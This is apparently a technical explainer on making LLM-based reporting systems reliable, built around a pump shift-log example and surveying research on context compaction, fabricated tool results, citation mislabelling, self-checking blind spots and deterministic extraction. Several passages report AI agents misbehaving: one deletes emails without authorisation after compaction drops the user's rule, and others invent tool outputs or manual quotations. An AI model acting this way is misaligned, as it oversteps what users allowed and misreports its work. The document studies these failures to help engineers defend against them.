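A long conversation can outgrow the context window. Many systems then use *compaction*, which replaces the conversation with a summary, usually written by a language model. If an engineer wrote "only give me pressures from the log" at the start of a shift, the summary may omit that instruction.

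Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied what happens to such rules, which they call side constraints. In their first experiment, an agent based on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete. The user had told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The user then sent a message, such as "continue", that did not authorise deletion.

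The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the rule, and in 28 of the 75 in which the summary omitted it. When the user restated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. This may be partly because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had only asked for suggestions.

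In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different rules into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. The compaction methods kept 17% of the rules on average. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its retention ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. The researchers also collected 126 rules from real software requests, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Retention was much higher in short conversations, at about 90% for some methods at 10,000 tokens. Rules near the end of a conversation also tended to be retained more often than early ones. Marking a rule as important helped somewhat, raising retention from 24.4% to 38.3% with one method. Rules about how to carry out the work, such as "check each pressure against the log before reporting it", were the least likely to be retained.

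The user has little reason to suspect any of this, because the agent obeyed the rule earlier, the conversation appears to continue normally, and many interfaces don't show the summary.

Wang and colleagues propose that a second, smaller model read each user message and keep a separate list of rules, which the software appends to the summary. This preserved over 90% of the rules. On test questions with two possible answers, one of which broke the rule, compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. The list is still only a request, and compliance could fall if the list is long, as it did in Eliav's essays with dozens of rules.

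A developer's rules should be safer in the system prompt, because the software sends it with every request. The log may be less safe, because if it is part of the conversation, compaction can replace it with a summary, and the model then has to report pressures from that summary. The study measured what happened to rules, so it doesn't show how often compaction changes source facts.

### Tool results without a tool call

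Many systems let a model request data from a tool, such as a program that looks up pressures in the log. In a common setup, the model writes an action, the software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes a final answer. But nothing in the sampling process makes the model stop after the action. It may write "look up the pressure for 05:15" and continue in the same reply with "Final answer: 5.4 bar". If the software accepts this answer, the lookup never runs, and the engineer gets an invented pressure instead of the logged 5.1 bar.

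This happened often in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), which tested 13 models on tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, gave priority to any line marked as a final answer. It also had no stop sequence, a piece of text that would have ended the model's reply after the action.

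The share of runs in which a model reported a tool result without running any tool ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, and was 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures are lower bounds because Gurram's automatic rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

The nine proprietary models produced 469 runs in which no tool ran. In all but seven of these, a single reply contained both the action and the final answer. Some of these answers were refusals or contained only placeholders, so they were not fabrications. A model acting as judge counted 272 of the 469 as fabricated.

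An answer of this kind is hard for a reader to detect because it is about the right city or patient and the value is plausible. Three people labelled 100 runs as correct or incorrect, using short descriptions of the tasks such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Gurram then compared their majority verdicts with those of a program that checks the logged tool calls and results. In eight runs, the majority had accepted a plausible result from an agent that had run no tool. A scoring method that only looked for matching words made the same mistake more often. It rated 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers correct on a set of tasks where the program accepted 5.6%.

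The rates depend heavily on the harness. Qwen2.5-14B ran tools in 61% of its tasks with this harness, but in 93.5% with native function calling, which has a dedicated format for tool requests. The simulated tools don't seem to be causing the fabrication, because a smaller test with four OpenAI models found it in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. Gurram suggests adding a stop sequence or rejecting any final answer that follows an action the software hasn't run. A developer could also tell the model to wait for the result, but this harness would accept the answer even if the model didn't wait.

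### Inferences labelled as facts

Some developers ask the model to label each statement as fact or interpretation and to cite a log entry for every fact. The model generates these labels and citations the same way it generates the rest of its text. It could write "Pump 3 was stopped because the seal was leaking", label it "fact" and cite entry A2. A2 exists and records that the operator stopped the pump, but it doesn't include a reason, so the cause is an inference. An engineer who looks up A2 will see that the pump was stopped and may not notice that the explanation is missing.

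Putting the citation at the end of a sentence adds another problem, because the model has already written the claim and the citation only has to be a likely continuation of it. The claim may come from the model's training, with a suitable-looking entry attached afterwards. If the entry happens to support the claim, the claim is still a source fact. But readers may take the citation as a sign that the model based the claim on the log, and a model that works this way will produce equally tidy citations when its training and the log disagree.

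Dasu and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B for code that relied on a processor behaviour that does not exist. The model invented a quotation from Intel's manual guaranteeing the behaviour, then built a program on it. The request didn't include the manual, so the model had no text to quote from. For a fictional algorithm, the same model credited a mixture of real and invented authors.

A model can also attach a false label to something real. In 43% of the hallucinated answers that Dasu and colleagues collected, the code could compile and run, and the error was a false claim in a comment, a name or the explanation. In some of these, the model wrote ordinary working code and attributed it to the fictional package. Ordinary tests may miss such errors because the code runs.

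A genuine citation can also fail to support a claim. In the pain study, a model under pressure gave a pain score of 10, with full confidence, to a transcript containing the words "10 inches". De and Pavuluri had asked the models to cite the relevant words, but they don't report which words this answer cited. If it had cited "10", the citation would have matched the transcript exactly but referred to a length rather than to pain.

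These examples show that the failure occurs, but neither study measured how often a model with the documents in its prompt mislabels an inference or adds a citation afterwards. That frequency can't be estimated from the rates for fictional packages or pain scores, because the models in those tests had no document containing the answer.

### How often programs rely on requests

Weng and colleagues' study of 496 model calls in 40 popular agent programs from GitHub gives the best indication of how widely developers depend on such rules. The researchers looked for both missing and existing rules by comparing what each call needed with what the program enforced.

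A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so reading the code alone would not have been enough. The researchers divided the work among four AI agents. The first described what a call had to achieve, without saying how the code did it. The second saw only this description and listed the rules the call needed, its "expected contract". The third saw only the code and listed the rules the program contained. The fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked the results of every step, in full or in a sample, and made 17,428 judgments in total.

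The programs contained 5,017 rules and enforced 78% of them in code. Most of the enforced rules applied before the model was called or to its reply. Of the rules that shaped the request itself, 67% were only stated to the model. Across all stages, about 1,100 rules were prompt-only, meaning they were stated to the model but not enforced in code. Of these, 268 rules in 27 programs were about form, such as the length of a list or a set of allowed names, which code can always check. Developers could therefore move roughly a quarter of the prompt-only rules into code without automating any judgement of meaning.

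About 82% of the calls had a code check both before and after the model's reply, but only 26 of the 492 calls that the researchers could assess (5.3%) met every rule in their expected contract. This standard is demanding because missing one rule is enough to fail it. If each call needed four rules and met each one independently 37% of the time, the overall rate in the study, only about 2% of calls would meet all four. The median call met a third of its contract, which better describes the typical program. Other analysts might have drawn up somewhat different contracts, although the reviewers agreed closely on these.

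Calls whose replies could steer the program or run as code were hardly better protected than the rest. Also, 71% of all model outputs went only to the program or to other models, so no person could catch an error before it took effect.

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the missing rules mattered in practice. They triggered 38 weaknesses, and a patch that enforced the missing rule in code stopped the original exploit in every case. Labelling untrusted text in the prompt, which they tried on three weaknesses, worked less consistently. It removed the effect in one and changed nothing in another, while the third had shown no effect to begin with. Another 22 weaknesses never triggered, 15 of them because the model or the provider's safety system declined to produce the harmful value. A developer could lose that protection by switching to a different model.

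The study excluded chatbots, question-answering programs and document-retrieval systems that only produce text, so a program that just writes the pump report would not have qualified. The 67% may be too low for such programs, because an agent program has to parse a reply before acting on it, which forces the developer to write at least some checks, while a program that only displays the reply can work without any.

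## Giving one model two roles, or having it check itself

Developers who find that one prompt isn't enough often divide the work among several. In the pump system, one prompt could request the logged pressures and another an explanation of them, or one could request a draft and another a check of that draft against the log. All the prompts can go to the same model, because a role is only instructions plus the text the software sends with them, so the text sent to the second role matters a great deal.

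| Arrangement | What the second role receives | Errors likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with "facts" and "interpretation" headings | The log and everything written so far | Inventions under either heading, and inferences under "facts" |
| Two calls that share a context | The log, the draft and the conversation behind it | Errors that the conversation makes plausible |
| Two calls with clean contexts | The log, and either the draft or a question about it | Errors the model would make again |
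| Two different models | The same material as with clean contexts | Errors that both models tend to make |
| A model and a program | The parts of the draft that the program can read | Errors in anything the program doesn't test |

### Two headings in one answer

Headings give the model a place to put an interpretation such as "the seal is failing", which might otherwise end up among the pressure readings. But the model decides what goes under each heading, so it can still put an invented claim such as "the seal was replaced" under "facts". Its interpretation may then build on that claim, because the claim is now part of the context for every later token.

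Models often fail to correct such an error as they continue writing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contained a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer was the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The "blind spot" compares how often the model still reached the right answer:

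$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in its own reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning. At that average, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in users' messages would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct the error but didn't. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that rarely show a writer correcting a mistake. Examples written by reasoning models contain many corrections, so models trained on them should be less affected.

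The order of the headings may matter too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on systems that automatically rewrite prompts, a model rated the quality of code in 54 directories. Its ratings matched the reference scores for 25 directories at first, and for 23 after four rounds of changes to the rating instructions. When the model had to write its reasons before its score, the matches rose to 28. The gain was small, and another model had produced most of the reference scores. Still, a developer only has to reorder the headings to put facts before interpretation, and the model then can't choose the facts to suit an explanation it has already written.

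### A second request in the same conversation

The software can instead ask for the check or the interpretation in a separate call, with the earlier conversation still in the context. The context then includes the log again, but also the draft and any mistaken reasoning that led to it.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested how much that material matters. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them.

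| What the reviewer received | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| The whole conversation and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| The original instructions and the finished text | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Only the finished text | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

The F1 score combines the two columns before it. A review in a clean context, with only the finished text, did significantly better than a second review in the same conversation. But it was not significantly better than a single review in the same conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that a clean context improves a first check. Song claimed this in an earlier version but withdrew the claim after excluding one run whose records he couldn't verify. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors, though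 the single review and the clean-context review each found about half of the factual errors.

Earlier research on self-correction also gives reasons for caution. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites 2024 work by Huang and colleagues in which models failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that whether self-correction helps depends on the task. It also separates revision that relies only on the model from revision guided by a search result, a program's output or a person. Improvement with such guidance doesn't show that a model can find its own mistakes. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that self-correction methods, including some that use outside feedback, improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but that reasoning models gained little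 from these methods.

### A second call with a clean context

The software can start a new conversation and send only the log and the draft. The checker then doesn't see the earlier reasoning, but it still reads "the seal was replaced" and may look for ways to fit that claim to the log. A stricter design hides the draft from the checker as well. The software sends the log with a question, such as "What happened to pump 3 between 03:40 and 05:15?", and compares the answer with the draft. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related method by Dhuliawala and colleagues, in which a model writes questions to fact-check its own text.

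This should help with a log, because the draft can't influence an answer if the model never sees it, and because finding one entry is easier than writing a whole report. Eliav's models nearly always found a fact that the text contained, at least in the shorter documents. *VeriHarness* (2026) adds that a checker can concentrate on one claim and look up evidence that the writer overlooked. If the software has several drafts, it can also direct the checker to the points where they differ. *VeriHarness* also warns that shared blind spots can persist when nobody examines a claim or the evidence can't settle it.

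A fresh context also doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake twice. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five, without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than the other models' errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those odds, a checker that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

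When the models answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they still gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. Reading a scan is much harder than reading a log, so the rate for the pump report should be lower. But a model that confuses two columns of the log may well confuse them again in a new conversation.

Narrower questions worked better. When a model's second answer differed from its first, the researchers had it name a visible detail that would decide between them. A fresh call then checked the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. For the pump, a similarly narrow question would be "Does any entry mention a new seal?"

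Tsui's results also suggest that a clean context helps only to a limited extent. When the software presented models' naturally occurring errors as text from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The 64.5% blind spot came from errors inserted for the experiment, which are often easier to recognise.

### Why a checker's accuracy can mislead

Suppose the pump system writes 100 reports, of which 5 contain an invented fact. One checker makes errors that are independent of the writer's and catches 90% of the bad reports. Another shares the writer's mistakes and catches 40%. Neither rejects a good report. (All these numbers are made up.)

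| | Independent errors | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reports caught | 4.5 | 2 |
| Bad reports approved | 0.5 | 3 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 99.5% | 97% |
| Approved reports that are bad | 0.5% | 3.1% |

An accuracy of 97% sounds good, but a checker that approved everything would be right 95% of the time. It is more useful to know how often the checker approves a report that is actually bad:

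$$\beta = P(\text{approved} \mid \text{bad})$$

Here $\beta$ is 0.1 for the first checker and 0.6 for the second. If a share $q$ of the reports is bad, a share $q\beta$ of all reports is both bad and approved.

The same model can have both values of $\beta$. It may catch 90% of the errors a tester plants or another model makes, but only 40% of its own. A developer who measured the checker on planted errors would expect 0.5 bad reports to get through, but 3 would.

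Running the check three times might not help either. If the checks were independent of one another, about 1.1 bad reports would survive all three, since $5 \times 0.6^3 \approx 1.1$. If the checker misses the same three reports every time, all three survive, and each now has three approvals. Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, a theoretical paper that has not been peer reviewed, states this as an inequality:

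$$I(T; A_1, \ldots, A_k \mid G) \le I(T; Z \mid G)$$

$T$ is whether the output $G$ is correct, $A_1$ to $A_k$ are the verdicts of $k$ checks, and $Z$ is the blind spots that the writer and checker share. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality assumes that, once $G$ and $Z$ are known, the verdicts carry no further information about whether the output is correct. Then no number of checks can provide more information about correctness than $Z$ does. The assumption fails if the checker gets new evidence, so looking up an entry again can be more useful than rereading the draft.

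A faulty checker also misleads the developer about how often the writer makes errors. In the example, the second checker rejects 2 reports in 100, so the writer seems to invent facts less than half as often as it really does. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured a similar gap on mathematics problems, using known answers that they withheld from the checker. In a single run of repeatedly retraining the writing model, the error rate estimated with the checker stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

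### Two different models

Using another company's model as the checker should reduce the overlap in mistakes. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. They calculated the verifier gain, which is the share of approved answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. In the pump example, the gain is 4.5 percentage points for the independent checker and 1.9 for the one that shares the writer's mistakes.

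Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by models of a different family. Besides shared mistakes, one reason may be that some models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

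Different models still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on the first, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the second, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. When both models were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

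Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. At least one model was correct on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared.

Kim and colleagues also had each judge model mark other models' answers against its own. The judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same provider, because they marked shared wrong answers as correct. A judge can therefore favour related models without recognising their style. A model may also miss its own errors simply because they are hard to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests the checking of advanced mathematics, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions. This is why Jin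 and colleagues adjusted for how convincing each writer's errors were.

The same difficulty arises when the writing model improves and the checker doesn't. Rajput and colleagues kept GPT-4o mini as the checker and varied the size of the writing model. The checker approved 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. On harder problems, GPT-4o mini approved 42% of wrong answers, while stronger checkers approved between 5% and 9%. But one of them, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected many correct ones.

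### Five agents on one model

New evidence may help more than a different model. In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) gave one model five roles, one of which could use web search results. They wrote 103 medical multiple-choice questions in which the most plausible answer was a drug that regulators had withdrawn, banned or put under a severe warning.

The first role sorts medical questions from other requests, which go to a general chat role. For a medical question, another role recommends a treatment, and an extractor reduces the recommendation to the names of the drug and the condition. An auditor compares those names with web search results from regulators. It doesn't receive the reasoning behind the recommendation, so its context is fairly clean. If the auditor rejects the drug, the question goes back to the recommending role with a list of banned drugs. This can happen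 up to three times, after which the system declines to recommend anything.

The five models tested recommended an unsafe drug for 90% to 99% of the questions with a single prompt, and for 36% to 41% with five roles. The researchers didn't test the roles without the web search, so dividing the work may have contributed little to the improvement. Every question was designed to elicit an unsafe recommendation, so a system that always declined would have had a perfect safety score, and the results don't show how often the auditor would reject a safe drug.

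A model extracts the names and interprets the search results, although Osama and colleagues call the process deterministic verification. Between 14% and 26% of calls to these roles produced no usable output. In the terms used for pump 3, the rule against unsafe drugs is still soft, but the evidence behind it is much better.

### Planning without supplying facts

Another way to divide the work is to give one role a task that requires no facts. *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge* (Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi, 2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to plan searches. The 1,596 training examples listed the information to look up and the steps for using it, but never the answers.

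In one example, the question is how long Elon Musk has been chief executive of X Corp. The plan's first steps are to look up who holds the post and compare the name with Musk's, so the final answer can reject a false assumption in the question. A planner of this kind, told to "write up last night's seal replacement", might first check whether the log records a replacement.

On 111 very difficult questions, the system answered 10.8% correctly (about 12) with the trained planner and 6.3% (about 7) with the same model following a planning prompt. The model alone, without search, answered 1.8% correctly (about 2). The advantage of training was therefore about five questions.

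Training the planner this way doesn't remove the facts it already learned, so it could still put one into a plan. Qwen3-8B without this training extracts facts from the search results and writes the final answer, with instructions to use only the material provided. So only the prompt enforces the boundary in the two roles where an invented fact is most likely to enter the report.

### A model and a program

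In the last arrangement, a program has a say that no model can overrule. Wahi's system has a model propose changes to a prompt and another role review them. Let $M$ be 1 if a proposed change passes every check made by code, and $T$ be 1 if the reviewing model approves it. The software applies the change only if

$$M \wedge T = 1$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so both must be 1. A rejection by code stands even if the model approves. The model is still useful for questions that code can't decide, such as whether a new instruction is too closely tailored to the test cases.

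In about 50 rounds of changes to prompts, code blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six had lowered the pass rate on the tests, and three contained instructions for the model to read files or run commands. Wahi's report doesn't show how many of the 13 the reviewing model would have stopped by itself. The system also controls changes to prompts rather than facts in reports.

The same rule could help with the pump report. Suppose that, of the five bad reports in the earlier example, three contain an invented pressure and two an invented event. A program that compares every pressure with the log catches the first three. If the model catches 40% of the other two, an average of 1.2 bad reports get through, compared with 3 when the model checks alone. The remaining bad reports all contain invented events, such as a seal replacement, which the system still relies on the model to catch.

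Code can also control which evidence counts. In *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), a model investigates a question about software by choosing sources and forming hypotheses. Code determines which findings to admit, how to grade them and when they justify a verdict. In the pump system, the model could cite A1 as evidence that the seal is failing. Code that applied the engineers' rule about two mentions of weeping would reject that verdict.

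*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) similarly divides the job of checking an agent's finished work among six model roles, and a program combines their findings into a verdict. On 445 recorded runs from a benchmark of command-line tasks, the system was more accurate than the best model-only checker in the comparison. In one case, the benchmark had rewarded a program that broke a stated requirement, and the system produced a test that anyone could run to confirm the fault.

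Both designs still rely on a model to read some of the evidence. If the model listed a second mention of weeping that isn't in the log, and the code didn't check the log for it, the engineers' rule would be applied correctly to a false input and produce "the seal is failing".

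## Letting software copy the facts

A checker looks for an invented pressure after the model has written it. A developer can instead have a program copy every source fact into the report and leave the model to select facts or comment on them. In most designs of this kind, the model gives the identifier of a log entry, passage or field, and the program looks up its contents.

### The shift-log system

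Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system, much like the pump report, that turns operators' shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew, dashboards and compliance records. In the first prototype, one prompt contained the whole log and the required layout, and the model wrote the complete summary in JSON, a text format for structured data. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. Some sections lacked their fields and others contained empty lists, so the next crew couldn't tell whether the shift had been quiet or the model had dropped the events.

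The engineers then listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and checked whether each corresponded one to one to a value already in the log. More than half did, including times, entry identifiers, the operator's severity grades and the original descriptions. The fields without a match included the type of a condition, whether a problem was still active and the follow-up tasks in a handover note. The sorting took hours rather than days. The engineers stored the result in a registry, a file that marks each field as "deterministic" (a program copies it) or "llm_required" (the model has to judge it).

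The registry led to a system with four passes:

1. **Extraction.** A program copies the deterministic fields, puts the events in order of time and keeps the original records for audits. No model takes part.
2. **Bounded questions.** The model decides which section of the summary each entry belongs in and fills in the fields marked "llm_required". Each answer carries the identifier of a log entry, so an engineer can trace a wrong classification to the entry it concerns.
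3. **Merge.** A program builds each output record from the original log entry and adds the model's answers only in the fields assigned to the model.
4. **Evidence mapping.** The model links each conclusion in the finished summary to log entries and states its confidence.

As before, $R(e,f)$ is the value that the log has in field $f$ of entry $e$. If $M(e,f)$ is the model's answer for the same field, the merged value is

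$$O(e,f) = \begin{cases} R(e,f) & \text{if } f \text{ is deterministic} \\ M(e,f) & \text{if } f \text{ is llm\_required} \end{cases}$$

$M$ doesn't appear in the first line, so nothing the model returns can change a deterministic field.

Evidence mapping has no such protection. The model writes the links, so it could link a conclusion to a real entry that doesn't support that conclusion. Microsoft calls this pass the newest and least validated.

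### Entry A1 in the merge

Suppose the pump report uses this design, with time, pressure, remark and severity marked as deterministic. The model only has to classify each event, but it also returns a severity of 4 for entry A1.

| Field of A1 | In the log | Returned by the model | In the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:10 | nothing | 02:10 |
| Pressure | 6.2 bar | nothing | 6.2 bar |
| Remark | "seal weeping" | nothing | "seal weeping" |
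| Severity | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Type of event | no such field | "leak" | "leak" |

The report gives severity 2 because the code copies the severity from entry A1 in the log and never copies the model's 4 into the record. The software also compares the two values and logs the difference as a violation, so the developer can see how often the model answers outside its task.

The program looks for the 03:40 pressure in entry A2, finds none and leaves the field empty. Roig's best model invented an answer to about 1% of questions about missing facts, whereas a program that only copies values invents none, however many gaps the log has.

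The guarantee depends on the registry. If a developer had marked severity as "llm_required", the same program would print 4. The model still judges the type of event, and it could also mix up its answers for A1 and A2.

The model also influences which entries appear. In Microsoft's published code, a section contains only the entries that the model assigned to it. If the model assigned A1 to no section, the leak would be missing from all of them, although the timeline from the extraction pass would still include it. An invented entry "A4" could not appear, because the code would stop with an error when it tried to look it up.

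### What 100% compliance measures

The engineers measured schema compliance, the share of summaries in which every required section had content. It was 0% for the single prompt and 47% for the first version with separate passes. Two rounds of fixes raised it to 73% and then 100%. The tests of the new system used 15 synthetic shift logs, so 47% is 7 summaries and 73% is 11.

All the failed summaries came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions, and each had an empty section. In some cases, this was because the merge needed at least one source record before it would state that there was nothing to report. In others, the operator had logged nothing at all, or the model had returned no follow-up tasks.

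The engineers' rule for these cases was to record the absence and never invent content. If a shift has no conditions, the program adds an entry dated to the start of the shift, saying what it examined and that it found nothing. If there are no follow-up tasks, the entry gives the number of conditions and the length of the handover note that the system reviewed. In the pump report, the empty field for 03:40 would become "no pressure recorded in A2".

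Such entries vary in reliability. A program can count the conditions in a log and confirm that there are none. The model identifies the follow-up tasks, so "no follow-ups identified" may only mean that the model missed one.

Absence entries count as content, so a summary can comply even if the model has missed every follow-up task. The rise from 0% to 100% shows that a program can guarantee the required sections exist, not that the classifications in them are right. Compliance also stayed at 100% when the engineers switched to another model, as expected if the program creates the sections.

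In the new system's tests, the copied fields always matched the source. Microsoft never measured how many values the prototype's single prompt got wrong. The engineers hadn't yet tried the new system on real logs or asked operators whether the team had sorted the fields correctly.

### Quoting by reference

A program can copy a log field by field, but manuals and medical guidelines are running text, so it has to copy passages from them. Matt Yeung and two colleagues at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, call their method of doing this "deterministic quoting". Yeung described it in April 2024, according to Willison (2025) in *Anthropic's new Citations API*.

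The software divides the documents into passages, preferably paragraphs, and gives each passage a unique reference. For each question, it searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt with their references. This general technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The prompt also includes instructions to comment in plain English and to quote whole passages with their references.

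After the model replies, the software discards the text of each quotation and keeps only the reference, which it uses to look up the original passage. The reader sees that passage in a blue box, apart from the model's commentary. If the reference matches no passage, the software treats the quotation as invalid. Suppose the model misquotes the pump's manual, writing that the seal should be replaced after 800 hours instead of 8,000. The blue box still shows 8,000, though the commentary next to it may repeat the error.

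In a preliminary test with 60 cases from a private dataset, Invetech compared this system with an ordinary RAG system. The blue boxes contained no invented text, as the design guarantees. Hallucinations outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%. The share of relevant quotations rose from 90% to 92%, and the share of questions answered from 83% to 88%. The last two gains amount to about one and three cases. The fall in hallucinations amounts to about six, but the new system also had a different prompt and different passages, so the lookup may not be the cause.

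Preparing the documents takes work. A full page is too long for a reader to check easily, and a passage that begins halfway through a section can be confusing. Each passage also needs a unique reference, which is harder to create when several documents have a "Section 1: Introduction" or the collection contains several revisions of the same document. If the model picks the reference for an old revision, the quotation will be exact but out of date.

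### Choosing which words to quote

*KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes VerbatimRAG, a system that answers clinicians' questions about patients' records by quoting single sentences from them. An extractor selects the relevant sentences, a language model drafts a template for the answer, and a program inserts the sentences into the template word for word.

In a public competition, the system scored 42.0% overall, compared with 30.7% for the organisers' baseline, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. VerbatimRAG found 56.8% of the sentences that annotators had marked as essential for answering each question. These made up 48.1% of the sentences it cited, so about half of its citations were real sentences from the record that the annotators didn't consider essential.

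An irrelevant sentence can become misleading inside a template. One answer begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and then lists three sentences from the record. One mentions a ruptured aneurysm, which is the reason for the operation, but another describes how well the wound is healing, which can't be a reason for it. The competition also limited answers to 75 words, and a language model shortened any that were too long, so their text was no longer necessarily verbatim.

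*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) applies VerbatimRAG to more than 114,000 research papers on language processing and studies the extractor in detail. The paper's own extractor is a small model with 150 million parameters. It can't add words because it only labels each token of a passage as evidence or not. Developers can also use a language model as the extractor, according to the project's website, *Verbatim RAG* (KR Labs). A program should then confirm that the text the model returns occurs in the source.

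The researchers tested the extractors on 20 computer-generated search queries, each paired with its five top-ranked passages. They marked the relevant words by hand and found nothing relevant in 53 of the 100 passages. In the table, precision is the share of an extractor's selected words that the researchers had also marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that the extractor selected. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

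| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the task | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Small, with a prompt for longer selections | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |

Even the small model, which had the highest F1, missed more than half of the relevant words, and about a third of its selections were irrelevant. But it correctly selected nothing in 60 of the 100 useless passages, compared with only 35 for Mistral Small.

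One query was for the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection. The search returned a passage about a hate speech dataset that didn't mention downsampling. The small model correctly selected nothing, but four other extractors selected unrelated details, such as the size of the dataset. A reader could easily have mistaken a number like that for the answer.

Relevance is partly a matter of judgement. For a query about parsing algorithms, the researchers marked 92 of about 4,700 characters in one passage and 1,447 of 1,902 in another. They did not measure how well the annotators agreed. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "hallucination-free question answering", which is fair if it means that every quoted word comes from a paper. But whether the quotation answers the question still depends on a model.

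### Citation features from model developers

*Citations*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes a built-in form of quotation by reference. The software splits each document into sentences, and the model adds citations to its claims in a fixed format. A program then converts each citation into a location in the document and the text there. An earlier version of *Citations* guarantees that every citation points to a real place in the documents.

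The model still writes the claim. It could write "7.1 bar at 02:10" and cite the log entry that records 6.2 bar. The citation would be valid, and the error would remain until a reader compared the two. The copied text may also be hard to understand on its own. In an example Willison published, the model wrote that AI developers had completely broken "the GPT-4 barrier". The copied passage begins "I’m relieved that this has changed completely", so a reader would need the preceding sentence to know what "this" means.

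Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that the feature will return a value or a citation for every field a developer requests, and it advises developers to check for both in their own code. A prompt that asks for only JSON may produce few or no citations.

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* leaves more work to the developer. The developer gives each source an identifier, the model writes identifiers next to its claims, and the developer's program looks up the sources. For most systems, the guide recommends citing passages, because citing whole documents is imprecise and citing line numbers is harder for the model.

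The guide's suggested prompt instructs the model never to invent source identifiers, but the sample code that reads the citations doesn't enforce this. It accepts any identifier made up of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, so "file99" would pass even if the developer had supplied only three files. OpenAI does tell developers to validate citations before displaying them, and to do that they need to add a step that compares each identifier with the list of sources.

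### Placeholders

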